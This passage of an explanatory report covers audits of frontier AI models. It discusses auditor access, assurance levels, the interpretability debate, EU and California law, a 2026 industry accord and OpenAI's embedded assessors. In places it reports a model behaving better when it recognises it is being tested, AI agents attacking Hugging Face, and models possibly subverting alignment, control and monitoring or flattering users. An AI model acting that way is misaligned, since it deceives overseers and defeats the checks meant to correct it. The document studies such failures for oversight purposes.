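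| Data and records | What the developer intended, what training rewarded, which incidents the company knew about | Which objective the model learned |

Developers worry that auditors with this much access could leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any analysis they like on the developer's servers without copying the weights, or giving them a mock model on which to prepare their tests. Running analyses on the servers requires care because some results reveal the weights. An auditor who learns that an activation is 0.5 and that its product with a weight is 0.6 can calculate that the weight is 1.2. Auditors can also work on site, just as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to nuclear facilities.

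### Levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion from evidence of very different strength. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence a conclusion deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole organisation.

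The report describes Level 1 as the peak of current practice and recommends it as a baseline for developers of leading models. For the most advanced of these developers, it recommends Level 2 as a near-term goal. Level 2 gives auditors more access to confidential information and relies less on the company's word. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At Level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

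An audit can rule out deception by the company without ruling out deception by the model. An honest company can hand over everything it has and still be wrong about its model's objectives, because it can't interpret the weights either. The levels mainly measure how much auditors depend on the developer, but a reader also needs to know how reliable the auditors' methods are. The report partly covers this under rigour, where it recommends that auditors choose their own criteria, protect tests from gaming and make their procedures reproducible where possible.

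It also recommends that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold, and that the findings lapse when those conditions change. A company may retrain a model or connect it to new tools within weeks of an audit. Even a small amount of further training could affect the claim about objectives, since researchers plant objectives in models that way.

### How much to stake on interpretability

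Better interpretability might establish that an unintended objective is absent, even if present methods can't. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the optimistic case in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He hopes for something like a medical scan that would reveal whether a model tends to deceive people or seek power. He argues that people can't settle such questions now because they can't observe a model thinking deceptively. He said Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

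Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott replied a few weeks later with *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that large networks are too complex to explain part by part, much as nobody predicts the weather by following individual molecules. They also argue that years of work had produced little of practical use. Researchers at Google DeepMind had spent months studying how one model picks the letter of a multiple-choice answer, and could explain it only partially. DeepMind had also made sparse autoencoders a lower priority after disappointing results.

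Hendrycks and Hiscott want auditors to keep looking inside models. They favour starting from patterns spread across many activations, such as one that accompanies dishonest answers, and testing whether changing the pattern changes the behaviour. They disagree with Amodei about which internal evidence to look for, but auditors would need white-box access under either approach.

Neel Nanda, who worked out how a small transformer does modular addition, doubts in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that either interpretability or behavioural testing will ever be reliable enough to certify a model as safe. He recommends using both, since one may catch what the other misses.

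The auditing games since then mostly support Nanda's view. Probes and verbal descriptions of activations both helped investigators, but neither was fully reliable. No method has come close to reliably detecting most problems in a model that nobody has tampered with, and his deadline is next year.

Developers already use some internal evidence in system cards, the reports they publish about new models. For example, Anthropic's September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes how the model often recognised that it was being tested, so its good behaviour in tests might not carry over to ordinary use. Researchers suppressed internal representations connected with recognising tests, and in some cases the model then misbehaved more. This result helped them judge how far to trust the tests, but it did not show what objectives the model had, and much of the rest of the assessment relied on behaviour.

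### What laws require

Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, and the EU did not accept it. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do so, when the documents are not enough to tell whether the developer has complied or when the Commission is investigating serious risks across the EU. The Commission can request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, "including source code".

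The article doesn't mention weights, although "technical means" seems broad enough to include them. An evaluator could therefore examine a model's behaviour and perhaps its internals, and the Commission can demand documents under a separate article. These enforcement powers have applied since August 2026. They let the Commission investigate when it has a reason to, but they don't require an independent audit of every model.

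California's SB 53, as signed in 2025, requires less. The largest developers have to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but they don't have to hire an auditor. Among other California proposals, the 2025 text of AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with the state, and SB 813 would let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify models. Enrolment could help people identify auditors and complain about them, but it doesn't determine whether an auditor examines weights, behaviour or paperwork.

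### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four layers. Companies promise to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, to bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and to have an independent board committee oversee this work.

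The outside auditor is to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". This is mainly an audit of the developer's procedures. A company could pass with a model that has an unintended objective if its monitoring worked as designed but wasn't designed to detect such objectives. A demanding auditor might well test the monitoring by trying to get bad behaviour past it, but the quoted text doesn't specify how thorough the assessment has to be. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement neither establishes a common auditor nor specifies a testing method. The companies are to develop standards together, and according to the text it may later make sense to turn these steps into law.

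### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised more than the Accord requires. In September 2026, Anthropic said it would let outside evaluators work inside the company with "access comparable to an employee's", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, Accenture partner for independent frontier AI evaluation*. The evaluators could watch training, speak to staff and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, similarly promised "employee-like access".

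More than 100 researchers and others responded with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They ask that evaluators keep full editorial control, take no payment that depends on their findings and have no other significant business with the companies they evaluate. Anthropic's first choice, the consultancy Accenture, has trouble meeting the last condition. Tom's Guide points out that the two companies already ran a joint business group, and Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for now. Anthropic says that it wants the state or a shared fund to pay in the long term, and that it is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would cover their own costs.

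Editorial control has also been disputed. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it only wanted to remove confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. But the same information may be both a trade secret and evidence about risk.

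### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes its description of their tasks:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work covertly against their developers' intentions | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring records |
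| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts, monitoring records |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents |
| Goodfire | Faults that arise during training | The internals of models |

Assessors may receive checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved during training. But METR's agreement describes sampling from them (running them and collecting the outputs). Only Goodfire is explicitly tasked with analysing a model's internals, and its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some findings. Goodfire's assessment is therefore the least like an independent audit, even though it examines the weights most closely.

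Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually clear terms. Transluce's staff will have six weeks from early December, with access to a handful of models and the unedited text of their reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment, and will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. But it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found an unintended objective in such a model, the public would not learn of it from the report, though a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would receive the full findings. This is a serious gap, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were internal.

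Transluce also says that this is not employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. thezvi adds that none of the four assessors is checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

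Apollo Research comes closest to auditing the claim about unintended objectives. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control, or that of their successors. OpenAI has divided the question into four claims, which need different evidence:

- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion. Apollo can examine this through training data and records of how OpenAI intervened in training.
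- Strong tests do not bring out subversion. This is a claim about a particular set of tests, so Apollo can check it by running them and adding harder ones.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use. This is a claim of absence about the past. In principle the records could cover every relevant case, but only if the monitoring recorded it.
- Monitoring would detect the reasoning behind subversion. Apollo could measure this by inserting known examples and counting how many the monitors catch.

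These are much better claims to audit than "no unintended objective", because each could fail a definite test. They are also narrower. All four could be true of a model whose unintended objective was to flatter its users, since flattery need not subvert anything. Apollo can also publish the limits of its work. It can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.
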